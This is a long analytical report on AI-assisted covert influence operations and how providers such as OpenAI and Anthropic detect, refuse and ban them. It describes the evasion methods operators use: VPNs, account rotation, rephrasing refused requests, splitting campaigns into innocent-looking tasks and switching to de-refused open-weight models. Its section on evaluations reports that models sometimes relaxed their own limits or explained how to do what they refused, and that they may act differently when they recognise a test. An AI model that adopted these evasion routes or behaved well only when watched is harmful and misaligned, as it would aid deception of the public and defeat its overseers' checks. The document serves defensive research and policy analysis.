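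Claude or ChatGPT could avoid part of the dilemma by offering the user one good template and suggesting that each member add their own reason. Residents with real objections would lose little. The agency would still have to write 200 reasons, although it could ask the AI for them in another conversation.

### Broad rules and narrow rules

OpenAI can enforce its ban on mass campaigning without knowing who the user is, because the number of messages and their subject are visible in the output. The ban applies whether or not the sender is honest, so much of the burden falls on honest campaigners. A well-funded candidate can hire staff to write emails to different groups of voters, while a volunteer running for a school board may have nobody to help. The 2023 rule made an exception for grassroots groups, but the current restrictions apply to everyone.

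Richer campaigns can also switch to another model if a provider bars them. In January 2024 OpenAI barred the start-up Delphi, which had made a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Delphi built it for a super PAC, an American political group that can raise unlimited money. *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, an item from The Verge, mentions that the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

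People also lose respect for broad rules that are easy to ignore. The Mozilla Foundation took about five minutes to get ChatGPT to produce personalised campaign advertisements, which OpenAI's policy forbade at the time. When a rule is this easy to break, it puts users who read and obey it at a disadvantage to those who never read it.

Anthropic's narrower rules are fairer to the volunteer, but a determined agency can appear to comply with them. The policy forbids hiding a sponsor but doesn't specify how visible the disclosure must be. An agency could name its client at the bottom of a web page that nobody visits and claim it had hidden nothing. It could also name as its sponsor a group called something like Friends of the Green Belt, which the warehouse company's rival had set up a week earlier. That would break the ban on fake organisations, but Anthropic is no better able than a social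 media platform to prove who paid.

The deleted targeting clause was easier to apply. Anthropic could have used it against at least part of the voter targeting for the platform aimed at Malaysia without proving deception. Now Anthropic would probably have to connect the targeting to a deceptive campaign. That is easy when the same customer also uses Claude to run fake accounts, but much harder when the customer runs them with another provider's model.

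Anthropic's approach seems better than OpenAI's for covert influence in particular. OpenAI defines campaigning in terms of candidates, parties and ballot measures, but many covert operations concern other subjects, such as chip exports, a war or an alleged cult leader. The ban on campaigning doesn't cover these, so OpenAI has to rely on its rules against deceit and lobbying, which it describes only briefly. An explicit clause on hidden sponsorship would restrict honest campaigners very little.

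### A licence after the download

A provider that runs its own model can at least close an account. The maker of an open-weight model loses this option when it publishes the files. It can attach a licence that bans using the model for covert influence operations, but it can't withdraw downloaded copies. It would also have no record of the request for 200 comments, no matter which of the four users made it.

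The model's maker is left with the threat of legal action. If it finds out that somebody has broken the licence, it can declare their permission void and perhaps sue. An advertising agency in Paris with a bank account and other clients has reason to worry about that, as does a hosting company that runs the model for paying customers. The hosting company can also see some of what its customers do, so it may be able to enforce a rule that the maker can't.

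Meta's licence terms have little force against a Russian network like CopyCop, which runs private copies of Llama 3. To enforce them, Meta would first have to prove that a particular article came from its model, then identify the people responsible and find a court whose judgment they would obey. The terms are also unlikely to deter an operator who is already prepared to break another country's election law.

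## How providers enforce the rules: refusals, monitoring and bans

A company that runs its own models has ways to enforce its rules besides threatening to sue. Its model can refuse a request, its software can flag a suspicious conversation, and its investigators can trace related accounts, look for the resulting posts, close the accounts and warn other companies. The public learns about this work mainly from the companies' own reports, and some of those companies have a stake in the debates that covert operators join.

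### Refusals

Refusing a request is the easiest kind of enforcement because nobody has to investigate anything. It works best when the harm is visible in the request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations, which the company named Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs. Users in the first asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and it refused to write personal attacks on him. The same users asked for comic strips about rising electricity prices, based on a genuine article in a regional newspaper, and ChatGPT supplied images of this kind. The insults were recognizable as personal attacks regardless of who requested them, but a local campaigner could just as well have requested the comic strips.

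A model can also refuse part of a request. A Tech and Tariffs user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" on social media and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but gave no ideas for collecting it.

The user behind Radio Lengo Songo's scripts in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to draw the security forces' attention to them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused, and that the user then attributed the material to anonymous sources. The refusal blocked one version of the text but didn't stop the operation. The user may also have learned from it which wording to avoid. A refusal hinders an operator who has other tools even less. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT declined to plan it.

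### Classifiers and tips

Separately from the model, Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for signs of a violation, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case suspicious and ordinary, and it can check far more conversations than any team could read.

The main problem with automated monitoring is that covert operators are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to covert operators, and its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would then flag about 10,000 honest users along with the 90 operators. More than 99 per cent of the flagged accounts would be innocent, so someone has to review them before the company closes any.

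To narrow the search, Anthropic builds new detections from the behaviour of operations it has already caught. It doesn't publish the details, which would help operators evade detection, but one possible signal is the rigid format of the prompts behind LKM's seventy newsrooms. A detection built on such habits will find operations that work like LKM but will probably miss those that work differently.

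Providers detect some operations themselves and learn of others through outside tips. Anthropic's systems found the platform aimed at Malaysia, and investigators then used the technical traces to map the rest of it. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, whose researchers also independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI's investigation of No Bell, the operation behind the invented Dr Godsin, started with a lead from Meta.

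The Central African case reflects poorly on the classifiers. Anthropic credits outsiders with the lead, even though the user forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry as well as producing the radio station's daily propaganda. Researchers who follow Wagner could start from the station and the people around it, but a classifier has no access to either.

An AI provider may see operators choosing targets and writing the material, whereas a social media company usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating. After the operators copy the text elsewhere, the AI provider has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to track it.

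### Linking accounts and finding posts

Investigators next have to work out how much of the operation they have found. LKM's shared hosting made this easier. In other cases, the operators reveal the connections themselves. Data Center Bandwagon's users uploaded a document about their strategy and asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. OpenAI concluded from this that they were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

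Investigators find out where the material went by searching the internet for text that the model wrote. OpenAI traced six of the seven Fish Food tweets to X this way. An exact match for a distinctive sentence is strong evidence, since the company has the draft and anyone can see the post. Even light editing makes the evidence weaker. In the former Sputnik Moldova editor's case, Anthropic found one Telegram post that matched Claude's text exactly, while RIA Novosti's headlines differed slightly from Claude's. This method doesn't work for text sent in private messages, because investigators can't search them.

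A match also doesn't identify the person who posted the text. The operator may have passed it to a colleague or a client, or someone unconnected may have copied it.

When investigators can't match posts to a model's output, they have to rely on how accounts behave. Beginning in late 2025, a group of X accounts claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data and that the leak had harmed their lives. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly reposted material from the Tech and Tariffs accounts. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. Most had few followers and a short history.

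OpenAI therefore considers it likely that both groups belonged to one network. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a matching sentence would be, because a commercial network can repost for several clients. An account that posted one of the Tech and Tariffs cartoons had also shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to establish a connection.

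### Bans and public reports

A ban closes the accounts that investigators have linked to an operation. Anthropic may also bar the organisation behind them, as it did with LKM, so that an employee can't open another account in the firm's name. But a ban on Claude doesn't remove the operation's fake profiles from X, so the provider has to tell others what it found to get them taken down.

Anthropic published a sample of LKM's web addresses, each with its X account, and made the full list available separately. It also published the identifier of the shared hosting setup. For the Malaysian platform, it listed domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. A platform or hosting company can search its own records for these without trusting Anthropic's account of who was responsible.

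Public reports on covert influence have become longer and more frequent since OpenAI described its first five operations in May 2024. By October 2026, the company had exposed 30. Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, covered one commercial influence network. It published two more reports that year, and its September 2026 report includes nine influence cases alongside others on hacking, fraud and surveillance. These totals don't show that covert operations have increased at the same rate, because the companies have also gained users and experience in looking for such operations.

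The reports can appear long after the ban. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have waited nine months to hear of some cases. Authorities and industry partners may have heard sooner, since Anthropic says it shared intelligence with them where appropriate.

### How well the refusals hold

Anthropic tests its models before release, partly to see whether they follow the usage policy. In April 2026 it reported results on 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, or about one mistake.

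Real operators usually spread their work over several requests, so Anthropic also simulates longer conversations in which an artificial user works towards an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90 per cent of these conversations and Opus 4.7 in 94 per cent.

Those results are good for a single conversation but less reassuring over an operator's working week. If each conversation were independent, an operator who held ten would have a 46 per cent chance of getting improper help from Opus 4.7 at least once, and a 65 per cent chance with Sonnet 4.6. Failures probably cluster around particular kinds of request, so the true odds depend on what the operator wants. A single failure may also produce only a few posts.

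Newer models have not clearly done better in long conversations. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes its tests of the model, Mythos 5.1 refused 299 of the 300 harmful election prompts and none of the legitimate ones. In simulated conversations about elections, a separate test from the one on influence operations above, it behaved appropriately 90 per cent of the time. The earlier Mythos 5 scored 93 per cent and Opus 5 scored 91 per cent, but the margins of error overlap.

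Anthropic has made its test for influence operations harder. Policy experts write 16 scenarios, each with a persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays the user in ten conversations per scenario and gradually reveals the deception. Some requests look like office work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing copy. A model now fails if it helps with part of a harmful task, even if it stops before the end.

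Mythos 5.1 handled one of these cases carefully. It wrote ordinary messages for a social media campaign, but refused to produce a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity to make the accounts look independent. Reviewers also found weaknesses across several subjects. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. In an election test, it repeatedly refused to write a list of supporters with invented identities, but while refusing it described how to make one.

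A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a general audit of the behaviour of the later Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the behaviour, or in which direction. The audit was separate from the influence tests, but the same doubt applies to them, since a simulated user who gradually reveals a plot may be quite easy to spot.

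### Running a campaign alone

Refusal tests don't show what a model could do for an operator who got past the refusals. To measure that, Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are test copies with less training to refuse harmful requests. Each model had tools for using simulated social media platforms, where it had to carry out a campaign despite moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the model had to use fake grassroots accounts to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to find social divisions and inflame them with emotional messages.

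In tests before Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, a helpful-only version met 59.5 per cent of the 70 criteria in the first scenario and 42.1 per cent in the second. Anthropic concluded that it would still need substantial human direction, particularly to manage personas and coordinate posts, and outside evaluators reached similar results. The fully trained version scored near zero because it generally refused to start.

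The company later changed the test. The newer version simulates a several-week campaign, with account bans and posting limits, and awards up to 32 points. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty. For the newer test, the table gives the median score at the hardest level. These scores can't be compared with the percentages from the older test.

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
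| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 (older test) | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 (older test) | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview (older test) | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Sonnet 5 (newer test) | 18.5 of 32 | 22.0 of 32 |
| Mythos 5 (newer test) | 24.0 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 |
| Opus 5 (newer test) | 23.5 of 32 | 26.0 of 32 |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer test) | 29.5 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Anthropic compares these scores with two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from beginning to end with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

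Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model was close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. The test also used targets simulated by Claude, and a simulated voter can't come to trust somebody or keep a changed opinion for a month. The definition of Tier 2 depends partly on such effects.

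Both reasons are sound, though the first is hardly grounds for a lower rating. The boundary is also rather loose. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as "well below" the ability needed for an autonomous operation, yet only 2.5 points separate it from Mythos 5.1 in the second scenario. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's marginal decisions about its main risk categories are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he grants that most of them turn out well. His complaint also applies here, although he wasn't writing about influence campaigns.

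The fully trained Mythos 5.1 refused the tasks, as Mythos Preview had. That is reassuring about users who openly ask Claude to suppress votes, but less so about operators who divide a campaign into innocent-looking tasks, as many in the providers' reports did. The influence operations in Anthropic's September report all used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than a Mythos-class model, and those models were evidently good enough for the operators' purposes.

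### Data centres and tariffs

Providers investigating covert campaigns sometimes find one about themselves. In a campaign called Data Center Bandwagon, likely fake accounts on X told Americans that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. The accounts posted comments and cartoons made with ChatGPT beside links to real news about the auctions in which a grid operator buys generating capacity. One of the hashtags, #datacentersuccess, did not fit the campaign's message against data centres.

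The operators had larger plans. One of their work reports analysed how to build lasting personas on Facebook. It described starting with posts about daily life and current affairs, and combining ordinary activity with paid advertising. It also recommended having backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms.

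Tech and Tariffs attacked American trade and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump and left out Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with comments. Their other requests used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they worked for.

Neither campaign seems to have reached many people. OpenAI considered them important because they showed what Chinese operators were trying out, and it compared the attacks on its own reputation to earlier attacks on rare-earth companies. In 2022, fake accounts from the Spamouflage network campaigned against a processing plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in Texas. That precedent makes a Chinese campaign against an American AI company more plausible.

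In late August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Those accounts claimed, some with cartoons, that data centres raised household bills and strained the grid, and that ordinary families were subsidising rich companies. X said it had suspended accounts that broke its authenticity rules.

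The 200 accounts were 0.1 per cent of the total. X gave no figures for their reach, no details about the operators or their ties to China, and no account of what the other 199,800 had been doing. The headlines made the claim sound more certain. For example, the Fox Business headline *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) omits the word "suspected", which appears in the article's summary.

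X's finding partly supports OpenAI's, since the subjects and the cartoons are alike, but X didn't say that it had found the same operation. Its statement that the accounts "could manipulate a legitimate debate" closely resembles OpenAI's wording in June. If X started from OpenAI's report, its finding is less independent than it looks. X isn't disinterested either, because Elon Musk, who controls it, also has an AI business with large data centres.

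### Blaming China for the opposition

Both companies said the debate was legitimate. But TechRadar also reported that Republicans had called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese psychological operation, even though Republicans led 55 per cent of that opposition. TechRadar cited an Axios report that pro-AI groups feared Chinese bots were promoting resistance in order to slow American construction.

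The two findings can't support the idea that opposition to data centres is Chinese. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity, and people can't have got their opinions from posts they never saw. The operators also took their argument from an American newspaper, so the concern about prices existed before they wrote about it. TechRadar notes that data support many of the worries about electricity demand and bills. Whether residents are right about the effect on prices doesn't depend on whether a Chinese campaign made the same argument.

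Knowing that some opponents are fake can still help the company that wants to build the data centre, because people can then dismiss an awkward question at a public meeting without answering it. OpenAI avoided dismissing opponents this way when it described the debate, but it also called data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership" and presented the case as part of a struggle between democratic and authoritarian AI. A reader could easily conclude that objecting to a data centre is unpatriotic.

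### Investigating one's own critics

As CyberScoop pointed out, OpenAI isn't neutral about data centres. It was even less neutral when it investigated the accounts that accused ChatGPT of leaking data, because they were attacking OpenAI itself and its models had apparently written none of their posts.

In OpenAI's defence, it published screenshots of posts from both campaigns, which outsiders could examine. X appears to have suspended the accounts in the quoted-tweet episode independently of OpenAI's assessment. The ratings also count in OpenAI's favour, since a company that wanted to blame China for its unpopularity would have had more reason to claim that the campaigns had worked. I trust OpenAI's finding that the operations existed more than its view of why they mattered, which depends on politics as much as on evidence.

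The choice of cases is harder to defend, because outsiders can't see what a provider left out. The Midas Project, not a provider, exposed the covert campaigns that favoured the AI industry, including the accounts that took Nvidia's side. But those posts show no clear sign of AI, so a provider may have had nothing to find. The published cases also don't all suit American foreign policy. OpenAI exposed Stoic, an Israeli firm, in its first report, and Anthropic's cases include a French agency and an operator linked to the United Arab Emirates.

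Outside confirmation is most convincing when it comes from somebody with different evidence and different interests. All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the Central African radio station for its own reasons, and its findings and Anthropic's support each other. The data-centre case has no such outside confirmation. An independent researcher with confidential access to the prompts could check whether they match the posts. If the researcher could also see the unpublished cases, they could judge whether the published ones were fairly selected.

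### The privacy cost

Such access would also make a privacy problem slightly worse, since the evidence consists of people's conversations. Providers can catch covert operators only by examining what users write, and very few users are covert operators. Some of the accounts a classifier wrongly flags will belong to campaigners, journalists or exiles, who write about politics at length for ordinary reasons and may have good reason not to want a company reading it.

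Monitoring also requires the company to keep conversations for a while. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable, the more widely available version of Anthropic's Mythos models, must let the company retain their data for 30 days. A month's history makes it much easier to connect requests that look harmless individually, but somebody could also steal that data or a court could demand it.

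People who have never used the model can lose privacy too. The MEK-linked users had Claude analyse a large archive of messages, and many of the people who wrote those messages presumably had no idea that an American company would process them. Investigators then had to handle some of the same sensitive material that made the operation dangerous.

Those people also stood to gain from the investigation, as did Li Ying and the other dissidents whom the Chinese operators harassed. The case for monitoring is strongest when an operation threatens particular people and weaker when it produces cartoons that hardly anyone sees, but providers use much the same systems for both. Under Anthropic's promise to inform authorities "where appropriate", the company decides when to share a user's conversations with a government. That discretion matters a good deal to an exile whose own government is asking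 for them.

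## Why operators continue after a ban

According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a covert operator who uses AI needs four things: a model that writes convincing text, regular access to it, a way to spread the text, and an audience the text can influence. Defenders could try to stop the operation at any of these points.

| Stage | Examples of what could be done | Who could do it |
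| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the model | Make its output easier to recognise; restrict the chips needed to train it | AI developers, governments |
| Access to the model | Limit who may use it and how much; protect it from theft | AI providers |
| Spreading the content | Share signs of AI content; ask people who post to prove they are human | Social media platforms, with AI providers |
| Belief | Teach readers to judge sources; give them tools for checking claims | Schools and other institutions, AI developers |

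A provider's ban only cuts off an operator's access to that provider's models. The operator can still use another company's model, build one or steal one, and it keeps its fake accounts, websites, staff and client.

The 2023 paper calls strict access rules a collective action problem. They work best if every provider adopts them, but a strict provider loses customers, and operators can move to a laxer one.

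### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the ChatGPT user who reported on China's "cyber special operations" asked for help in discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan had six parts:

- post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them
- attack her views on immigration, with complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
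- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

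OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards. The posts carried memes on the plan's themes, including one with Takaichi pasted into a photograph of a Japanese nationalist leader. None of the material seems to have come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably had another image generator. In November, accounts with the same memes switched to a more idiomatic version of the hashtag, which suggests that nobody fluent in Japanese had checked the first one.

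The posts on X and Pixiv typically got no engagement, and the user's unit did little better elsewhere. By its own count, it had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

The refusal can't explain these results, because the campaign went ahead within about two weeks and social media platforms then removed many of its accounts. The unit may also have had other models. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Other updates described AI systems running on the operators' own machines for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI couldn't confirm these claims, and nobody outside the operation knows whether it used those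 models for the Takaichi campaign.

The case also shows a disadvantage of banning people quickly. If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it would never have seen the status report, which contained the hashtag that led its investigators to the posts. But leaving the account open also let the user get editing help in the meantime.

### Moving to another provider

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network that wrote comments for X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan. The operators used OpenAI's models for nearly every step, including inventing biographies, analysing other people's posts, and drafting and proofreading replies in many languages. Investigators identified about 150 of the network's social media accounts. None had a large following, and the most popular on X had 222 followers.

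OpenAI cut off the operators' access in early June 2024, and the accounts it had identified stopped posting. Some started again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI.

A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the actor behind A2Z to an "influence-as-a-service" business that Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025 for using Claude to manage its personas. Both operations promoted the United Arab Emirates to investors and businesses. The link doesn't show when the operator started using Claude. The operator may have turned to Claude because of the ban, or may have had accounts with both companies all along.

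OpenAI says more of the operators it catches now use several models. A ban by one provider may leave them able to continue with the other models they already use.

Providers can reduce this advantage by telling one another what they find. OpenAI made the A2Z connection because Anthropic had published details of its case. In 2026, OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned operator's return to its platform, and that tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator who ordered posts in batches of 50. A shared blacklist would reduce the advantage more, but if one company banned an exile or campaigner by mistake, that person would lose access to all of them.

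### Running a private model

An operator who runs an open-weight model has no provider to ban them. The best-documented example is CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, which set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

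Dougan explained the appeal of a private model at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, complaining that Western models were biased and that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news. The network runs a version of Llama 3 that other developers had probably altered to refuse fewer requests.

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built its own AI server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its work. Russian military intelligence helped pay for the server and the rent of the apartment that housed it. The prospect of a ban therefore added to the operation's costs, even without an actual ban.

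Using a private model probably also lowered the quality of the operation's articles. In February 2025, one of its fake American news sites published a passage in which the model discussed the request to rewrite an article and gave January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Other leftover text shows that the model failed to return its output in the data format the operators had requested. Recorded Future notes that altering a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Careless operators also leave such traces when they use commercial models, so the private model may not be the only cause.

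CopyCop's stories spread widely despite these mistakes. Recorded Future says that they routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and that the network has reached Five before, which is higher than most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have caught. Its success came mainly from faked videos, invented whistleblowers and a group of pro-Russian influencers who spread the stories. A better language model would have improved the AI articles, which mattered least and were largely there to make the websites look like newspapers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own inventions or attracted any mention on social media.

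### Returning to the same provider

Some operators go back to the company that excluded them. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but people working for three Iranian state-aligned institutions got in with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They then told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. The Chinese users behind Tech and Tariffs also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. A country block probably keeps out casual users, but it does little to stop a government office with a budget.

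Other operators spread their work across many accounts. The person behind the fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29. Anthropic expects this person to try again, so it has built detections around the operation's behaviour. A new account has a new email address, but the operation's program requested the same fixed batch of content every time. The operator could change that format once they realise it identifies them.

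Operators whose request is refused can rephrase it if their account is still open, as the manager of the Central African radio station did with the staff loyalty scores. The Malaysian platform's operators did the same after Claude identified one of their dossiers as material for political defamation and objected to language that suggested a psychological operation. This is one reason providers also look at what an account does over time.

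The Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News came back after OpenAI publicly described banning it in October 2024. A year later, the company reported that it had banned new accounts working for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain. A marketing company seems to have run the operation, since the users also wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling.

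The operators had changed their methods. The original operation had used an unusual number of AI-generated images, but the new accounts mostly asked for text, including scripts for short news videos. In the most elaborate cases, the operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked it for a prompt for each piece to use in another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the script into French. Some of the videos had an AI-generated newsreader, whose appearance changed several times during 2025.

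The operation used more tools but still attracted only a small audience. Its main X account, for Newstop Africa, had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation from Category Three to Two, because the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the apparent partnerships with British websites behind the higher rating were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to put their articles on the sites without the owners' knowledge.

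### Work that never reached the model

A ban also doesn't affect the work people did without the provider's model. In the Central African case, Anthropic inferred from the templates and standing instructions that the operators had done most of their planning before they used Claude. Claude turned their decisions into scripts, but a local journalist could have written them, and radio stations produced scripts without such models before 2022.

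The Chinese "cyber special operations" relied on people even more. One draft report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and the user referred to more than 100 tactics. The user said operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident about their public statements, while others forged US county court documents to try to get a social media platform to remove content. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures as genuine. OpenAI couldn't check many of these claims, but if they are true, ChatGPT's role was to edit reports about the operations.

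*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* also makes the general point that influence operations don't need AI to succeed, and that restrictions on AI can therefore only add to other defences.

### The daily price of being banned

A simple calculation shows when a ban is worth worrying about. Suppose an operator expects to lose each account eventually and spreads the cost of replacing it over the days when it works:

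**daily price of being banned = cost of getting back in / days an account survives**

The figures below are illustrative. A replacement account costs $20 in fees and labour. In the last column, the operator also pays four employees $50 a day each while they are idle for ten days, until somebody restores access and restarts the work. Getting back in then costs $2,020.

| Days an account survives | Replacement account only | Replacement and ten idle days |
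| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $6.67 | $673 |
| 30 | $0.67 | $67 |
| 90 | $0.22 | $22 |

If an account lasts 30 days, replacing it adds about a third of one per cent to a wage bill of $200 a day, a negligible amount. Including the idle time, a ban raises the bill by a third. Most of the cost of a ban is lost time, which an operator can avoid by keeping a second model ready. Musser's analysis of monitoring implies that a ban can't cost an operator more in the long run than switching to an open-weight model.

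Operators also lose less if the provider closes their accounts one at a time. Somebody with 29 accounts who loses one can carry on with the other 28. If investigators link all 29 first and close them together, the operator has to pay for 29 replacements, or $580 in this example, and can't continue until they are ready. It may well be better to take an extra week to find all the accounts than to ban the first one immediately, as long as the operation isn't threatening anybody during that week.

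The calculation excludes the risk of arrest or exposure. It also assigns every day the same value, although a campaign that loses the ten days before an election loses far more than wages.

### What bans achieve

The best evidence that a ban can disrupt an operation is that the A2Z accounts went silent from early June to late August 2024, through the European Parliament, French and British elections. OpenAI thinks the operators were vulnerable because they had relied on its models at so many steps, all of which were disrupted at once when they lost access. That is plausible, since the network apparently didn't have enough human writers to carry on without a model. OpenAI also shared information with other companies, so social media platforms may have contributed to the silence. They can't have suspended all the accounts, though, since some were able to start again.

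Bans also come with evidence that outsiders could hardly get otherwise, such as the Chinese user's status reports. Old cases also help explain new ones. The same user mentioned a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about dissidents, and that phrase matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in May 2024.

Social media platforms can use information from AI providers to investigate accounts on their own services. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes ChatGPT users who wrote articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. After OpenAI shared what it knew, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection. OpenAI could recognise its own text on Instagram, but it needed Meta to see who was logging in.

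Some users don't get what they ask for. Two people who seemed to work for Chinese government bodies asked ChatGPT who was paying for an X account that criticised the government, and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI reports that they got only public information, which didn't include the answers. Claude also refused to name people as militants in the Central African Republic, though the user found another way to present the material.

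Publicity has mixed effects on the operators. VIGINUM observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators may have lost a method they liked, but they may also have learned from the reports which method to drop. OpenAI has seen a scam network avoid em-dashes, as the user behind Dr Godsin did. Anyone running fake accounts can read the providers' reports and take similar precautions.

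### Telling a reduction from a move

To find out whether bans reduce covert activity or only move it, researchers would have to follow an operation after it lost its AI account. They could list the operation's social media accounts before the ban, add any new ones the operators opened, and count posts for several months before and after the ban. They would also need to track similar operations that had not yet been banned, because posting also rises and falls with elections and news. The ban reduced activity if the total fell and stayed low, but only moved it if the total recovered and the new posts showed signs of another model. The A2Z case offers the dates, the known accounts and a partial recovery, but no comparison group and no count of replacement accounts.

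Researchers should record errors, replies from real people and media coverage as well as counting posts, because CopyCop shows that a network can publish a great deal with a worse model.

Platform takedowns make the comparison harder. When a provider closes an account and warns X in the same week, researchers can't tell which company's action caused the drop. Delaying the warning would give cleaner data but leave the fake accounts running, which would be hard to justify if they were harassing someone. Researchers could instead look for past cases in which the platforms happened to act several weeks later.

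Providers could now publish how many banned operators they recognised again within a year, how long each one stayed away, and how many accounts each had used. Nobody can calculate a return rate from individual case reports, because the companies choose which cases to describe. Even a full count would be too low, because providers can't tell an operator who returns unrecognised from one who gave up. They could find some of the missing operators by comparing records with one another. Operators who had switched to a private model would not appear in any company's records, so researchers would have to look for them through their posts.

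## How platforms and researchers detect coordinated accounts

Operators who run a private model leave no records with an AI provider, but their fake accounts still have to post where other people can see them. Investigators can compare the accounts and find suspicious patterns that aren't visible in any single one, such as fifty personas sharing the same ten obscure links.

### The similarity network

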